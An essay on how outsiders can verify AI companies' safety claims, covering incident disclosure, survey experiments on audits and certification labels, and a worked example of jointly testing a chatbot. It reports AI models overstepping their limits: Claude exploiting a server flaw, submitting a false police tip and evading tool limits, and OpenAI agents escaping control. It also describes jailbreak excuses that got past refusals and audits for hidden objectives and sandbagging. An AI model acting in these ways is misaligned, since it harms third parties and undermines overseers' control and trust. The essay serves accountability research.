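On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of things its Claude models did without permission. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

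Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but without the names, readers cannot ask most of the organisations whether they agree about the impact.

One case became easier to check because the Philadelphia police spoke publicly. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police searched their records and found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. The police had no reason to protect Anthropic, and their account supports the company's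 view that the incident did little harm.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates this to 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip and two days before Anthropic's report came out. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the police's anger at hearing about it months late. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and any time it then waited before telling the police. Outsiders would need the company's records to know how long each took.

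SB 53 would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report the tip, since nobody was hurt and it posed no risk of catastrophe. Disclosing something embarrassing without a clear legal duty is some evidence of honesty. But Anthropic could still decide when to publish, what to leave out and how to describe the severity. It could make a future report easier to verify by publishing a hash of the full version alongside it, then releasing that version once the affected organisations have fixed their systems.

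When an outsider discovers an incident, the company has less control over when it becomes public. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later. The institute also disclosed that it had deliberately given the model internet access, which it has since stopped doing in such tests. Revealing this weakness in its own practice makes its report somewhat more credible to a reader who distrusts government.

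### When a company reports nothing

A company with no published incidents may have had none, missed them or kept them secret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company had a serious incident during the year. If the company would have found and published 90% of such incidents, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 9%. If it would have published only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

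Finding incidents takes effort, and legal deadlines that start at discovery don't penalise a company for searching slowly. The intrusion that Anthropic's first scan missed happened in January, about seven months before the company found it. Counting published incidents can also mislead people about which company is safest, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will look worse.

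OpenAI's public and private disclosures also look very different. In September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune. Two months later, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* stated that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may not be comparable, since one report can cover many incidents and "lost control" may be the Attorney General's phrase. But anyone who relied on the public reports could easily have underestimated the problem.

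The lawsuit also concerns conduct that outsiders could not have checked. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier escapes, learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, and broke its own internal policies. These are one side's allegations, but a trial could make OpenAI produce records that support or refute them.

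Even state investigators may struggle to get a full list of incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the Attorney General's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, watchdogs without subpoena powers have little chance of compiling a full list.

### What employees can reveal

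Employees may know when a company's conduct differs from its documents. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

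These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw colleagues skip a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new rules also don't cover disclosures to journalists, and reports to officials stay confidential, so someone who distrusts officials may never learn what an employee reported.

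A good written policy doesn't guarantee that staff feel free to speak. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise the company.

Employees' statements also vary in value as evidence. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who see a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". They may be well placed to judge, but a prediction doesn't show that OpenAI broke a particular promise. A dated internal message stating that a required test was unfinished on release day would be much stronger evidence. The leaker might have a grievance or work for a rival, but anyone could compare the message with the company's published report, and the company could respond by releasing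 the test records.

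## Whether being checked changes what sceptics believe

Researchers test whether checks change minds by randomly assigning people different information about a check and comparing their beliefs afterwards. The most informative experiments concern elections, where audits are routine and many people distrust the count. Experiments on AI are newer and mostly test certification labels or measure which certifiers people prefer.

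Most of the AI studies report averages, which can hide how sceptics reacted. Suppose trust rises by 15 points among the 60% of people who already had some trust in AI companies and does not change among the sceptics, who make up the other 40%. The average still rises by nine points.

### Telling voters about an audit

In a post-election audit, officials or contractors recheck a sample of ballots against the reported count. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hearing about audits makes voters more confident. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for the study after the November 2022 elections. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race, and the researchers randomly varied what people read about audits. The table shows the change in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people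 who read nothing about audits.

| What people read about audits | The right candidate won | The election was accurate and secure | Votes counted as voters intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits did not change the outcome | +0.5 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| The same, but one state found a 0.02% difference in the count | +6.0 | +4.0 | +2.8 |
| The same, but one state found a 1% difference in the count | +5.5 | +2.2 | +2.9 |

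Each estimate has a margin of error of about five points, so only the rises of 6.0 and 5.5 are statistically significant. Both are small compared with the differences between people. These figures exclude respondents who failed attention checks. With those respondents included, the rise after the 1% difference shrank to 3.4 points and could have been due to chance.

Telling people only that audits had changed nothing had no measurable effect on their confidence. They became more confident only when they also read about a specific error, perhaps because a figure led them to think that someone had really looked. The difference between the two results is only just statistically significant, so it might not appear if the experiment were repeated.

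People reacted in much the same way to a 1% error as to a 0.02% error, although the first is 50 times as large. Jaffe and colleagues consider this rational because neither error changed the winner. Treating the two errors alike would be a mistake with many AI safety claims. If the painkiller chatbot's maker claims a rate of dangerous advice below 0.1%, an audit that finds 0.02% supports the claim and one that finds 1% refutes it.

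Republicans were reading about a Democratic victory, so party is a rough guide to scepticism here. Among people who read nothing about audits, Republicans were about 45 points less confident than Democrats that the right candidate had won. Reading about the 0.02% error raised Republicans' confidence by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about nine, and Democrats' by about three. Reading about the 1% error raised Republicans' confidence by only about three points. News of an audit may have made some sceptics more confident, but even the larger estimate would close only about a sixth of the gap between the parties.

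The experiment also suggests that announcing an audit can backfire with people who know little about the subject. Reading that audits had changed nothing lowered confidence in the counting of votes by about 19 points among people who scored lowest on a short political quiz, but raised it by about four points among those who scored highest. Someone who had never worried about the count might take the word "audit" as a sign of trouble. Jaffe and colleagues divided their sample in several ways, so one striking difference could be due to chance, but the two versions that mentioned an error produced a similar pattern.

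A later version of this research, *Trust in the Count* by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues, is due to appear in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They say in the abstract that their findings reinforce the expectation that audits increase trust. This is more confident than the 2023 draft, which described the effect of reassuring audit results as very weak.

Showing people a real audit may raise their confidence more than describing an imaginary one. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in the days before the 2024 election. A randomly chosen group saw a one-page graphic about a real jurisdiction's audit, and the graphic raised their confidence in that jurisdiction's elections. The Elections Group advises election officials, who want audits to raise confidence.

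### How the audit is done and who does it

Jaffe and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, the method Lundgren and Tallberg used to study AI regulation. Each person saw three pairs of imaginary counties and, in each pair, chose the county whose election result they trusted more. The counties differed at random in six ways: the share of ballots audited, the number of miscounted ballots found, who did the audit, what happened to its results, which party won, and whether the race was for president or a school board.

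Publishing audit results had the largest effect. People favoured counties that posted them publicly and were most wary of those that kept them secret. Giving the results to the media also helped. Auditing 10% of ballots inspired more confidence than auditing 1%. The number of miscounted ballots had no consistent effect. Finding 10 raised confidence slightly, while finding none or 100 made no clear difference. These error counts are all small, and the researchers do not claim that voters would ignore a very large error.

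On average, people preferred an outside contractor to state or local officials, but this varied by party. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired reviewers from outside the election office to examine the 2020 presidential vote, and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. People in one political camp could react the same way to an AI auditor with ties to the other.

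These choices show which kind of audit people prefer. That is weaker evidence than a change of mind, because someone who believed neither county's result still had to pick one. When people rated their confidence in each county separately, publication and the share of ballots audited still affected their ratings.

### When people dislike the result

Some people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In the conjoint experiment, partisans had more confidence in elections that their own party had won. *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* reports an experiment conducted after the 2018 midterms, when many prominent Republicans were alleging fraud without evidence. Reading such claims lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump. A few sentences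 from a trusted politician can therefore undo some of the confidence an audit creates, and they take far less effort to produce than an audit.

Republicans, Democrats and independents reacted similarly to most features of an audit, including the number of errors it found, so motivated reasoning did not override all other influences.

A gap between the parties also doesn't prove that either is unreasonable. Democrats who had watched the Arizona review had a track record to judge by. Likewise, someone with strong reasons to think a model is unsafe should trust an auditor somewhat less for declaring it safe.

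Researchers could separate these explanations better by asking people to judge an auditor and its methods before revealing the result. People who approve of the methods but then reject the result without giving a new reason are probably starting from the conclusion they want.

### Whom people accept as a certifier of AI

In experiments on AI, people give companies little credit for checking themselves. In a 2026 survey experiment, 3,002 respondents rewarded firms for having audits but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports a similar result from 203 people in Germany. The certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other factor tested. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost none.

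The German participants also cared about what the certificate covered. For high-risk uses, they put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the company's development process or management. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's general management of AI worked best. This is some reason to think that a sceptic worried about a dangerous model will want to hear about the model rather than the company's procedures. Both studies report averages, so they don't show whether sceptics reacted like everyone else.

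An external certifier may not help if it is a business. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 British adults about eight uses of AI, such as reading medical scans and setting insurance prices. Each person rated one randomly chosen kind of certifier from 1 (very much disapprove) to 7 (very much approve). Government averaged 4.79, a non-governmental organisation 4.47, a commercial auditor 4.19, and a company that certified itself 4.17.

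Government did significantly better than the commercial auditor and the self-certifying company, but the other differences could be due to chance. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood how a commercial audit differs from self-certification. Or people may expect paid auditors to please their clients, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Either way, the result is awkward for laws like the one in Illinois, which rely on auditors that companies choose and pay.

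The preference for government appeared in health and public safety but not in finance or social benefits. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because they had identified it as the European country with the lowest trust in government, but they did not separately analyse people who distrust government. They found that political orientation made no significant difference to approval.

In Singapore, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, tested what companies themselves can do to win trust. They asked 600 people to grade imaginary AI companies and estimated how much each feature raised the grade:

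| Feature of the company | Compared with | Rise in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its technology works | No explanations | 1.82 |
| Has a vision of the benefits to society and listens to customers | Neither | 1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Its own internal standards | 0.62 |
| Follows national standards | Its own internal standards | 0.47 |
| Technology copes with many complex situations | Technology copes only with standard ones | 0.14 |

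Participants read that the company provided an explanation but never saw one, and this alone had about 13 times the effect of more capable technology. The comparison is slightly unfair, because even the least capable technology worked in ordinary conditions, so nobody was choosing between a safe product and a dangerous one. Still, a company could apparently gain more by promising to explain itself than by improving its product.

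Prissé and colleagues found that people who already trusted AI applications gave higher grades. They adjusted their estimates for this, but that adjustment doesn't show whether distrustful people responded differently to explanations or standards.

### What a label does

A certification label condenses an audit into a symbol, as an organic label does for food. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each chose a high-stakes use of AI, such as screening job applicants, and a low-stakes one, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss scheme with 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

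The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 francs towards the survey, though Scharowski and colleagues say independent researchers carried out all the work.

The changes in trust varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, about three in ten people did not become more trusting of the high-stakes system. Scharowski and colleagues did not analyse sceptics separately, so these could be the people who distrusted AI from the start. Their data are public, but comparing people with low and high first ratings would not show whether this is true, because anyone who happened to give an unusually low first rating would tend to give a higher one the second time, with or without a label.

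de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, did compare people who saw a label with people who did not. Across three experiments, labels raised trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, and a label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The first experiment recruited its 128 participants through social media and direct messages. They were 28 years old on average and mostly lived in Germany, so they may not resemble a sceptical public. None of the researchers' hypotheses concerned people who distrusted AI beforehand.

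*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence that labels for AI increased trust. Wischnewski and colleagues drew on a theory that labels have most effect on systems that seem moderately trustworthy, and less on those that people already strongly trust or distrust. If the theory is right, labels will do least to increase trust among the most determined sceptics.

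### Trust that a system hasn't earned

Only the label on the AI systems changed in the Swiss survey. A badge with no real checks behind it might have raised trust just as much, and the survey could not have shown the difference. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a label without information about accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

The Gujarat experiment shows how a label could mislead people on a large scale. If every plant that passed its soot and dust test under the old, lenient system had received a label, more than half of all plants would have carried one while breaking the limit. Greater public trust in the label would have misled more people.

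Labels can also cause undeserved distrust. De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled AI system made people trust unlabelled ones less. But as Scharowski and colleagues point out, a missing label can mean either that a product failed its audit or that nobody has audited it. A small developer with a safe model could lose customers because it could not afford an auditor.

To tell deserved trust from undeserved trust, an experiment has to include bad results and worthless audits as well as good ones. Researchers could describe a company's safety claim to everyone, then vary at random how good the auditor is and whether it endorses the claim. Afterwards they would ask how likely the claim is to be true, instead of how much people trust AI. The useful measure is a difference:

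belief after a competent auditor endorses the claim − belief after a competent auditor rejects it

People who are equally confident in a safety claim whether it passes or fails an audit have learned nothing from the audit. A sceptic who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true whatever the auditor finds is ignoring the evidence as much as an enthusiast who always gives it 90%.

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for judging the answers. In the first section's example, a reader who had heard only the company's claim was 61% confident in it. The table shows how confident that reader should end up.

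| Auditor's record | After it endorses the claim | After it refuses to |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 88% | 17% |
| Endorses 90% of all claims, true or false | 61% | 61% |

The researchers shouldn't expect many people to get these numbers exactly right. But if an endorsement from the undiscriminating auditor raised belief as much as one from the discriminating auditor, endorsements would be persuading people regardless of their value as evidence.

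Such an experiment should measure people's trust in AI companies and in government some days beforehand, so that the researchers can analyse those who distrust both without reminding them of their distrust. In the Swiss survey, first ratings of high-stakes systems had a standard deviation of about 31 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need roughly 185 sceptics in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference.

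Testing the four combinations in the table, plus a group that hears of no audit, would take about 930 sceptics. If 40% to 60% of American adults distrust both AI companies and government, finding that many would mean surveying about 1,550 to 2,300 people. That is close to the size of Jaffe and colleagues' sample, so the cost is not prohibitive. The German study, with 203 people, was far too small to answer this question.

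### Announcing a result

An auditor should name itself and say who chose and paid it. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), Thinks Insight & Strategy's report on focus groups for the British government, found that people cared at least as much about who had checked an AI system as about how it was checked. The 35 participants wanted an expert body with no stake in the profits, though some doubted that government was competent to do the checking. The split over election contractors suggests that no single auditor will satisfy everyone, so a result signed by auditors from opposing camps should convince more people.

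Participants also reacted very differently to terms that specialists use for similar things, and few had a clear idea of what "AI assurance" involved.

| Term | What participants made of it | How much it reassured them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Like seat belts and airbags; easy to picture | A lot |
| Risk assessment | Familiar from work; deals directly with their worries | A lot |
| Validation | A formal, independent check | A lot |
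| Audit | Thorough and regular, but by whom, and of what? | Somewhat |
| Performance testing | Something companies do to improve their products | Somewhat |
| Formal verification | Jargon | Little |
| Bias audit | Jargon; an odd pair of words | Little |
| Trusted third party | Could be an independent body or a business | Little |

To computer scientists, formal verification means a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which can be much stronger evidence than a safety test. Anyone announcing a cryptographic or mathematical proof therefore needs to say in ordinary words what someone checked and what they found. The participants included people earlier government research had classed as distrusting data sceptics. Thinks Insight & Strategy quotes several of them but does not report their views as a group.

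Auditors should publish their full results, since publication raised confidence more than anything else in the election experiment and secrecy did the most damage. They should also say how much they examined, because voters gave more credit to larger samples. They should report small errors and say how large an error would have refuted the claim. Voters did not lose confidence over small errors, and a figure reassured them more than a statement that nothing had changed.

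News of an audit may alarm people who know little about audits, so if the check was routine, the auditor should say so at the start. The auditor should also warn people early if the results will be late. UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication* describes an experiment with 10,000 Americans in which even a brief message from officials helped maintain trust during a delay.

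Certifiers that award labels should publish a list of the systems that failed and those still waiting for an audit. Without one, the public can't reliably tell what a missing label means.

A good announcement may not be enough for the uses of AI that frighten people most. Most of the focus-group participants were generally content to rely on a certificate, but many would not get into a certified self-driving car until they had seen other people use one.

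## A worked example: one claim checked by parties who distrust each other

The company, the claim and the test results in this example are invented. A company says its chatbot gives dangerous self-harm advice in fewer than 1% of conversations with users who say they are 13. A children's charity thinks the true figure is higher and suspects the company of hiding it. A trade association that supports the company thinks the charity would publish anything that made AI look bad. They agree to test the claim together, without involving any government.

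Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. Under the rules of the University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project*, each side must describe the other's position fairly. The two sides agree in advance on a test that could change their minds, and publish the results jointly whoever turns out to be right.

They have to agree in advance because people are good at explaining away results they don't like. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes experiments he designed to refute a theory held by his wife, Anne Treisman. She would accept beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, then within minutes of seeing that result find a reason why it didn't. When she refuted one of his predictions, he did the same. Kahneman thought people do this in good faith, since it is much easier to find an explanation once you know what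 it has to explain.

### Agreeing what the claim means

The charity and the association first have to settle who counts as a user who says they are 13. The company might mean someone who registers as 13, while the charity might include a child who registers as an adult and mentions their age in a chat. The difference can matter. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the American watchdog group Common Sense Media sent about 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to its teenage version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

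In the example, the two sides limit the claim to accounts registered as 13. They also limit it to conversations about self-harm, because almost any chatbot would pass if chats about homework counted. They say in the published claim that it does not cover children who register as adults.

Next they define what counts as a failure. They must do this before seeing the results, as Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT show. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the group's mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT's version for teenagers, the share of answers to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could report that ChatGPT had become either worse or better. *Preregistration for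 Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that such outcome switching can make chance findings look solid.

The two sides agree that the chatbot fails a conversation if it explains how to self-harm, helps the child hide an injury from adults, or argues against getting help. A chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss the subject at all, so they also count unhelpful refusals and report them separately.

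### Setting the pass mark and the sample size

The company has to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For k failures in n conversations, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

P(k or fewer failures in n conversations, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

With no failures, this gives the 3/n rule. The claim passes with at most 4 failures in 1,000, where the bound is about 0.9%. A fifth failure raises the bound to about 1.05%, which is too high to support the claim.

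The association may find this harsh, since five failures in 1,000 is half the claimed limit. A good chatbot can easily fail the test through bad luck. The table shows the chance of passing for different true failure rates and sample sizes.

| True failure rate | 1,000 conversations (at most 4 failures) | 2,000 conversations (at most 12) | 3,000 conversations (at most 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
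| 0.5% | 44% | 79% | 92% |
| 0.7% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 1% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

This company expects a failure rate of 0.2%, based on its own tests, so it accepts 1,000 conversations. A company that expected about 0.5% should insist on 3,000. The charity is equally protected whatever the number of conversations, because a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would rarely pass.

The two sides agree that 16 or more failures would refute the claim, since a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would produce that many only about 5% of the time. Five to 15 failures would miss the pass mark but be inconclusive.

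They also agree not to stop the test early. Suppose the company could declare success after 300 conversations with no failures, or after 500 with at most one, and otherwise continue to 1,000. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass about 8% of the time instead of 3%.

### Writing and locking the test

Each side writes 500 conversations, each a fixed series of messages from an imaginary child. The charity writes difficult ones. In some, the child says the information is for a friend or a presentation. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that these excuses could easily get around ChatGPT's refusals. The association writes plainer messages that it considers more typical.

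The two sides don't need to agree on which half is more realistic, because they will report results for each half as well as the total. If all four permitted failures came from the charity's half, the chatbot would pass overall, but the upper bound for that half would be about 1.8% (four failures in 500). The charity could then fairly say that the test does not support the claim for harder conversations. Separate results also help if the association leaks its questions to the company, which could train the chatbot on them. Neither half is a random sample of what real 13-year-olds write, so the result applies only to conversations like those in the test.

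Before the company releases the version they will test, both sides choose an arbiter, who checks the scripts for duplicates and publishes a hash of the questions and rules in a transparency log. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends this order: settle the method on existing models, commit to it, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Of six models released after the researchers made such a commitment, four would still have given a misleading result under at least one choice of settings. The researchers therefore had to fix their settings before seeing results, as well as test a newer model.

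### Running the test

Results can depend on who runs an experiment. Marilyn Schlitz, who believed there was evidence for psychic ability, and Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, studied whether people can sense being stared at from a distance. In *Experimenter effects and the remote detection of staring*, each ran separate sessions in the same place, with the same equipment and participants from the same pool. *Of two minds*, by Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, reports that Schlitz got significant results in their first two collaborations and Wiseman did not. A third study did not reproduce the difference, so it may have been chance. Even so, a reader who saw only one experimenter's results would have been misled.

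Sealed hardware runs the test and produces an attestation. The company loads the model, with its filters and hidden instructions, and the arbiter loads the scripts. At the speed of the prototype described earlier, 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about six days. The drawback of fixed scripts is that the imaginary child can't react to what the chatbot says.

Sceptics and believers in psychic ability also designed the Transparent Psi Project together. According to *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, the project deposited data in a repository in real time, which makes later changes easy to trace. The answers about self-harm in this example may be too dangerous to publish immediately, so the sealed machine publishes a hash of each batch instead.

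### Scoring without knowing who wrote what

The arbiter shuffles the conversations and removes anything that shows which side wrote them. A scorer from each side then marks all 1,000. The arbiter also mixes in 40 extra answers that both sides have already agreed were failures. If a scorer misses many of these, readers will know the scorer was careless or lenient.

Suppose both scorers mark the same three conversations as failures and disagree about four others. The chatbot passes if none of those four count as failures and fails if they all do. Under the written rules, the arbiter decides these cases without knowing who voted which way. The arbiter counts one of the four as a failure, so the total is four and the chatbot just passes. The report includes both scorers' votes so that readers can see how close the result was. Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its own graders agreed,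 which makes it harder to judge how much its figures depend on disputed answers.

### Repeating a sample on the public app

A consumer group then picks 300 of the scripts at random and sends them through ordinary accounts on the public app. The same two scorers grade the app's answers blind. The group shows the company its findings before publication but does not let the company approve or edit its work. Common Sense Media describes the same rule for its own reviews in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

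In a sample of 300 conversations, no failures would support the claim and seven or more would refute it. This sample can reliably detect only a large problem. If the app failed 2% of the time, the chance of seeing seven or more failures would be about 39%. At 3%, it would be about 80%.

The company must approve the account settings before the test. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts despite explicit messages about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the findings, it said accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work, and it later added this to a help page. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for longer than that, and stood by its interpretation. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't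 work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that much of the testing might have finished before the controls were active.

The two could have avoided most of this argument by agreeing on the setup first. ABC News also reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The group nevertheless rated the product an unacceptable risk for children, so the funding evidently did not lead to a favourable rating.

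### When the app does worse

Suppose the consumer group finds seven failures in 300 conversations. Under the agreed rule, this refutes the claim for the app, even though the sealed model passed. If the two systems had the same true failure rate, the app would account for seven or more of the 11 combined failures only about once in 200 tests.

The charity suspects that the company put a better-behaved model in the sealed hardware, so it asks for evidence of which model the app was using. The company suspects a fault in the consumer group's accounts and asks for the saved transcripts. The company must also list every difference it knows of between the two systems, such as a newer version, a missing filter or a memory of earlier chats.

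Kahneman's protocol requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and lets each propose another experiment. The company proposes running the seven failed scripts 20 times each on both the app and the sealed hardware, all on the same day. If the scripts often fail on the app but never in the sealed hardware, the product probably differs from the tested system in some important way. If they fail about equally often on both, the sealed run probably passed by luck.

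The charity proposes 300 new scripts of the same difficulty. If both systems do much worse on these than on the old ones, the company may have trained on the test. Until the two sides have finished, the company must not advertise the sealed result without mentioning the app. The charity is allowed to report the gap but not to call it fraud, since an outdated filter could also cause it.

### Publishing whatever the test shows

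Both sides signed an agreement to publish everything on a fixed date, except dangerous details in the chatbot's answers. If one side withdraws, the other can publish alone. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) found that people who had completed such projects recommended written agreements and a neutral arbiter. One said that everyone on their project had agreed to continue with the paper whichever side's theory the data supported.

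Before the test, the charity had estimated a failure rate of 1.5% and the association 0.2%. The sealed run's four failures in 1,000 are nearly 150 times as likely at a rate of 0.2% as at 1.5%, which strongly favours the association's estimate. The app result favours the charity's estimate even more strongly, by more than 25,000 to one. Each estimate fits one system and is badly wrong for the other. Both sides also made wrong predictions in Kahneman's three experimental collaborations.

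The two sides may not change their minds much. Isch and colleagues heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent. All these scholars had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey missed collaborations that collapsed.

Even an agreement about how to interpret the results may not end the argument. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, supporters of two rival theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and what they would mean. The results, from 256 participants, challenged important parts of both theories. Supporters of one theory then published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. In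 the chatbot example, outsiders could at least compare any new interpretation with what the same people had signed beforehand.

Joint supervision doesn't prevent mistakes either. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reported on the Transparent Psi Project. A later correction to the paper credits James E. Kennedy, who audited the project after publication, with finding errors. The charity and the association should therefore keep their full records for a later auditor.

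### Whom a reader must still trust

| Step | Whom a reader must still trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the claim | At least one side to notice important gaps | Both overlook a common danger |
| Writing the scripts | The charity to write hard but realistic ones | It writes messages no child would send, or misses an obvious weakness |
| Publishing the hash | People who compare copies of the log | The log's operator shows different versions to different people |
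| Running the test | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and experts who check the software | Someone forges the attestation |
| Scoring | The arbiter on disputes, and at least one scorer to spot each failure | The arbiter favours one side, or both scorers miss a failure |
| Repeating it on the app | The consumer group, and the company not to give its accounts special treatment | The group misreports answers, or the company recognises its accounts |
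| Publishing | Whoever removes the dangerous details | They also remove something embarrassing |

The arbiter has the most power because one decision about a disputed conversation could have changed the sealed result. A reader who doesn't trust either side's choice of arbiter could ask two new scorers to regrade the answers.

### The same procedure for a hidden objective

Suppose the company now claims "the model has no hidden objectives". This is an absence claim, and much of the procedure stops working. The charity can't write a script to expose an objective it can't describe, and the two sides can't define what counts as a failed conversation if the model conceals its objective well.

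Without failures to count, the pass mark and the sample size have no meaning. Blind scoring would not help, and the consumer group would probably see the same harmless answers on the app. The hash, the attestation and the agreement to publish would still work, but they would prove only that a particular model had given those answers.

The two sides could test a search method instead. The charity would plant objectives in some copies of the model and leave others alone, and a team chosen by both sides would inspect the copies without knowing which were which. *AuditBench* (2026) describes two earlier exercises of this kind. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues mentioned earlier, three of four teams found the planted objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. Searchers can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so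 each new round needs new models or new searchers.

Three successes out of four is a weak basis for confidence, especially as all the teams searched the same model. Even if they had been four fair trials of one method, its true success rate could be as low as about 25%. A reader who starts at a 10% chance of a hidden objective should lower that estimate after a search finds nothing, to about 3% if the method finds 75% of such objectives but only to about 8% if it finds 25%.

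More trials would narrow that range for planted objectives. But the charity could still argue that objectives that arise by accident in training would be harder to find than planted ones, and neither side knows how to write a test that would settle this.
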